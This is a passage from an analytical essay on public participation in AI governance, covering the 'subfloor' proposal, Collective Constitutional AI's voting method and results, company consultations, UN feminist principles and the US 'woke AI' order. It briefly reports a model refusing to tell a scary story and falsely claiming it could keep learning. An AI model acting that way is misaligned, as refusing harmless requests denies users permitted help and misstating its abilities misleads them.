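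UbuntuAI, an exploratory project, came closer to sharing power. It proposed that African artists build a collection of their work together and license it to AI developers for payment. It could offer the artists more control partly because it dealt with only one kind of work.

### A layer in the middle

Suresh and colleagues therefore propose putting most participation above the foundation model. They call the product people use the "surface", and the layer between it and the foundation the "subfloor". Organisations in a single field, such as health care, would run the subfloor and share data, tests and rules. Their main example is software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes.

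| Layer | Who runs it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | An AI company | How to train a model that handles speech and text in general |
| Subfloor | Patient organisations, with medical and legal advisers | Which recordings to add, which mistakes to test for, and rules for use |
| Surface | A clinic with its patients and staff | Whether to use the software at all, and how |

The software might misunderstand some accents and dialects, or put a stereotype about a patient into her record. An AI company isn't well placed to find all such problems, and a single clinic has too few recordings. Suppose 40 clinics each have one recording each from 20 patients who speak African American Language, a dialect with its own grammar, and the software makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of the recordings. One clinic's estimate of that rate would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage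 points. Pooling all 800 recordings would reduce it to about 2 points.

With a subfloor, the work could go like this:

1. An organisation in a mostly Black community collects recordings, and Black midwives identify mistakes that would be dangerous in maternity care. An organisation of Asian-American immigrants does the same for its members' accents and is most worried about mental health.
2. The organisations pool their recordings, use them to adapt one speech recogniser, and regularly test it for the risks each of them named.
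3. A clinic that is considering the software shows the test results to its own patients and staff, who may decide against it.
4. If they accept it, the clinic tests it on local speech. Patients can check their notes and can still ask the doctor to turn it off.

People could also use the subfloor to put pressure on the company that makes the underlying model. Journalists object that AI companies train models on their articles without paying, but few can afford to sue. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a union such as the NewsGuild could help writers and publishers bargain together for a licence. A technique called SILO would keep their articles in a separate store, which a model uses only when it answers a question. A writer could then withdraw an article without anyone having to retrain the model.

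The proposal has some problems, most of which its designers acknowledge. If the medical software invents a symptom, the company, the patient organisations and the clinic can all blame one another. An adapted model also inherits faults from the model it is built on. Running a subfloor takes a lot of work, often from people with little time to spare. Someone also has to decide how broad a field each subfloor should cover, because one for the whole English language would concentrate power again.

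The three case studies are hypothetical. The nearest real example may be the project in Montréal that Mushkani describes in *The urban right to AI*. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped build a collection of 37,710 comparisons between pictures of public spaces. They compared the pictures on six criteria, which the project distilled from 634 ideas the communities had proposed. Mushkani used the comparisons to adapt Stable Diffusion XL, a general image generator.

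Residents then made 2,100 judgements about pictures from the two versions. They preferred the adapted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. So the communities' data changed the model in a direction that residents tended to like, but more than half the time they had no preference. Mushkani thinks cities should treat this neutrality as information about contested values and not force it into a single score.

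The Montréal project has two parts of a subfloor, shared data and an adapted model, but its rules for how cities should buy, audit and renew such systems are still a proposal. Te Hiku Media has firmer control of its data, but its work covers one language rather than a field like medicine. Nobody seems to have put all the parts of a subfloor together.

### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-documented attempt to let the public shape a general-purpose model focused on the underlying model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains its models partly with a method called Constitutional AI, in which the company writes a list of principles, or "constitution". A model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better, and training then rewards answers like the ones it picked. Because the principles are in plain English, people don't need technical training to write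 them.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into technology, asked Americans to write a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the steps:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. It couldn't match them by race. The researchers admitted only people who already knew something about generative AI, because others had sent in confused answers during a pilot.
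2. The researchers wrote 21 sample statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." Seven drew on Anthropic's own constitution.
3. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on Polis, a website for gathering the opinions of large groups. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. In total they cast 38,252 votes.
4. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements that a constitution couldn't put into effect. This left 275.
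5. Software sorted the participants into two groups that voted in similar ways, and the researchers ranked the statements by their support in both.
6. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so the researchers took the highest-ranked statements until they also had 95. They merged similar ones and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The final list had 75 principles.

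The ranking in step 5 multiplies the share of each group that agrees:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

To be included, a statement needed a score of about 0.723, calculated by multiplying the two groups' agreement rates. Group A had 708 members and group B had 386. If 95 percent of A and 60 percent of B agreed with a statement, about 83 percent of all participants would support it, but its score would be 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, so it would be excluded. The larger group therefore could not simply outvote the smaller one.

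*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a step towards more democratic AI, but also as a kind of majority rule. The comparison to majority rule is fair, because the formula only protects people who vote as a bloc. Suppose 2 percent of participants, spread evenly across the two groups, all reject a statement. If 90 percent of everyone else agrees with it, support in each group is 88.2 percent and the score is 0.78, which is high enough for the statement to get in.

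### What the public wanted and what the model did

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes both the public's constitution and Anthropic's own, which share about half their ideas. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to disabled people. It has none of the four principles in Anthropic's version about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries, even though the sample statements included one about respecting non-Western perspectives. The participants were American and had no particular reason to think about users elsewhere.

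Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both scored about 72 percent on a broad test of knowledge, and people who chatted with them found them similarly helpful and harmless. On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question is ambiguous, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. The difference was small, and with only one model for each constitution, it is hard to know how much of it would reappear if the training were repeated.

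Some principles had effects that voters may not have expected. The public wanted the "least scary" response, so the model refused to tell a scary story. The public also wanted an AI that learned from its mistakes. When the researchers asked the model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and described continuous improvement. The model with Anthropic's constitution replied, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training. Participants had voted on general statements without seeing examples of how a model would apply them.

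The researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a given principle. In its own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's team says it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. The team also doubts that it could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors. A community that wrote its own constitution would have the same difficulty training a model on it.

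### How much authority companies gave the public

The exercise gave participants a lot of influence over a research model but very little over Claude. Anthropic later said it had added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In January 2026 the company replaced that constitution with a much longer document. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the document as the company's vision for the model's values and says it directly shapes Claude's behaviour. *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026) is a public discussion of how to write such documents by an Anthropic employee who helped write this one. Outsiders can now debate the text in detail, but Anthropic decides what goes into it.

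OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes how the company began in 2023 by paying for experiments in democratic processes. According to Suresh and colleagues, many of these experiments produced reports or lists of principles without explaining how to use them. In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of about 1,000 people around the world. The company compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and revised some passages where the two differed. This gave the public more influence over a working product than Anthropic's experiment had, though OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on. In its policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) lists "democratization" as the first of its five principles.

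Anthropic's largest recent exercise was a much looser consultation, which asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. The foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) quotes some of their answers as examples of how AI already helps people, including one from a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother. The answers may well influence the company's plans, but the survey gave nobody a vote on those plans. It also reached only people who had chosen to use Claude, which left out people who avoid AI or deal with it only through a landlord or a welfare office.

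All of these exercises are consultation on the scales in earlier sections, though the public constitution also involved some inclusion. They mostly concern how a model should behave. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of American voters said AI was moving too fast. A voter can't express that view by choosing between rules for a chatbot. If a participant in the 2023 exercise had written "Stop building this", the moderators would probably have had to remove it, because no constitution can put it into effect. This looks like the legibility trap that Pandey and Saxena describe.

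### A sample of the public or the people most at risk

Anthropic considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning before choosing a representative sample. The two methods address different complaints about who shapes AI.

The best argument for a random sample is that a general-purpose model affects nearly everyone, so everyone should have an equal chance of being asked. With one, nobody has to decide which groups count as affected, or which activists speak for them. A sample also includes people who would never join a campaign or come to a meeting. If a company wants to know whether its chatbot should give opinions on abortion, for example, it is hard to see why one group's answer should count for more than another's.

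The best argument for consulting the people most at risk is that the harm isn't spread equally. According to figures cited by speakers at a UN meeting in July 2026, 99 percent of deepfakes are sexual and 96 percent target women and girls. Half of a representative sample would be men, who have much less reason to worry about this. Small groups would have even less influence. In a sample of 1,002 people, a group that makes up half a percent of adults would have about five members, too few to win any vote and probably too few for anyone to notice how they voted. The researchers also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, to protect privacy and avoid speaking for particular groups, so their analysis can't show whether women or older people wanted different rules.

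Some of the people at risk wouldn't be in the sample. In its advice to the UN, the Gender in Digital Coalition (2026) points to women in poorer countries who label data, moderate violent content or assemble electronics, and to communities near data centres. The coalition wants each session of the UN's talks on AI to start with affected communities because, it argues, the first speakers set the terms for everyone else. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) had earlier proposed that the people at greatest risk lead the design of safeguards, in consultation with governments and companies.

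The coalition supports its case with the work of Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources. She found that the most durable arrangements often came from the communities closest to the resource. But her cases were typically fisheries, forests and pastures, where people knew who the users were, and a chatbot has no such defined group of users. Her work better supports participation at the subfloor, where a field or community might be able to define its members.

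Whoever decides which people are "the most at risk" also gains power. The networks Anthropic considered consist largely of people who work in AI or study it. These people may notice things that Anthropic's staff miss, but they are a different group from the women who label Anthropic's data.

A company could combine the two methods by recruiting extra people from groups at risk and treating each group as a separate bloc in the formula. Suppose 90 percent of each original group supports a statement, but only half of a third group, made up of disabled participants, does. The score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.41, so the disabled participants can block it. But each added group makes agreement harder. With five groups, a statement that 90 percent of every group supports scores only 0.59 and fails. The researchers would have to lower the threshold or limit the number of groups, and either way they would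 again be deciding whose objections count.

A sample of the public seems better suited to deciding a model's general manner, because everyone has a similar stake in it. People at risk have a stronger claim to decide questions about particular dangers, such as whether an image generator will undress a real woman in a photograph. They know more about how abusers would use the generator, and they would bear nearly all of the harm.

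### The feminist principles of July 2026

Governments have also begun to argue about whose values AI should reflect. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Just before the meeting, the Gender in Digital Coalition published *Feminist Guiding Principles and Commitments for Global AI Governance* (2026). The coalition dates from 2023 and includes civil society groups and international organisations, according to CADE's *Gender in Digital Coalition publishes principles for inclusive AI governance*.

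The coalition argues, much as Wajcman does, that AI systems reproduce the inequalities of the societies that make them, and that the people these systems harm most have little say in them. It concludes that governments should put gender equality and human rights at the centre of AI governance, and it attaches commitments and recommendations to each principle.

In its earlier advice to the UN, the coalition called for developers or public bodies to assess a system's effects on women and gender-diverse people before deploying it. It wanted governments to ban some harmful uses and suspend systems that threaten human rights until safeguards were in place. It also wanted money for translation and for organisations' running costs, since a travel grant doesn't help a group that can't afford to prepare. The coalition acknowledged that governments could use the international monitoring of online abuse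 it proposed to persecute the activists it was trying to protect.

None of this is binding, and the Dialogue itself made it hard for people to be heard. *The design of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Geneva Graduate Institute, 2026), a feminist commentary on the event, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries registered, but visa problems kept others away. Side events overlapped, and one on gender drew mostly women who already agreed with the speakers. On the main stage, gender appeared mainly as statistics about deepfakes. At one plenary, participants wrote comments on sticky notes and handed them to staff on the way out. The commentary argues that organisers should judge inclusion by how a conversation works rather than by how many people attend.

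### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that makes models less accurate, and criticizes concepts including intersectionality, unconscious bias and systemic racism. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers.

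The order tells agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. A model should be "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral, which means its developers shouldn't deliberately build in partisan judgements. The order doesn't directly regulate models that companies sell to anyone else. The White House budget office issued rules for agencies' purchases in December 2025. In August 2026, *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) cited the order and these rules as signs of the government's intense interest in the values of AI models. The paper argues that regulating what companies write in documents such as Claude's constitution raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government has more freedom when choosing what to buy, but a company that wants federal contracts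 may prefer to change its model for everyone instead of maintaining two.

The order and the feminist principles start from a similar complaint, that a small group of developers has put its own values into systems everyone else has to use. The image generator's developers, for example, had apparently tried to correct for the white faces that dominate training data, and produced false pictures of history that users hadn't asked for. A technofeminist could accept that criticism. But the order treats a model as neutral when developers leave it alone, while feminists reply that the training data and the categories already favour some people over others.

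The public constitution gives neither side much support. The sample statements included one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and a participant proposed that nobody should train AI on the principles of DEI. Neither became a principle. The participants wanted a model that was as unbiased and objective as possible and that encouraged acceptance of people of different races, religions and sexual orientations. Most of the participants apparently saw no conflict between those two wishes, though a federal official might.

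The order's demand for accuracy also gives developers a reason to keep testing models on groups such as Black women. A face recogniser that fails on a third of them is inaccurate by any standard, and developers can measure these failures without accepting any theory of their cause. But a company that wants a federal contract may hesitate to call the test intersectional.
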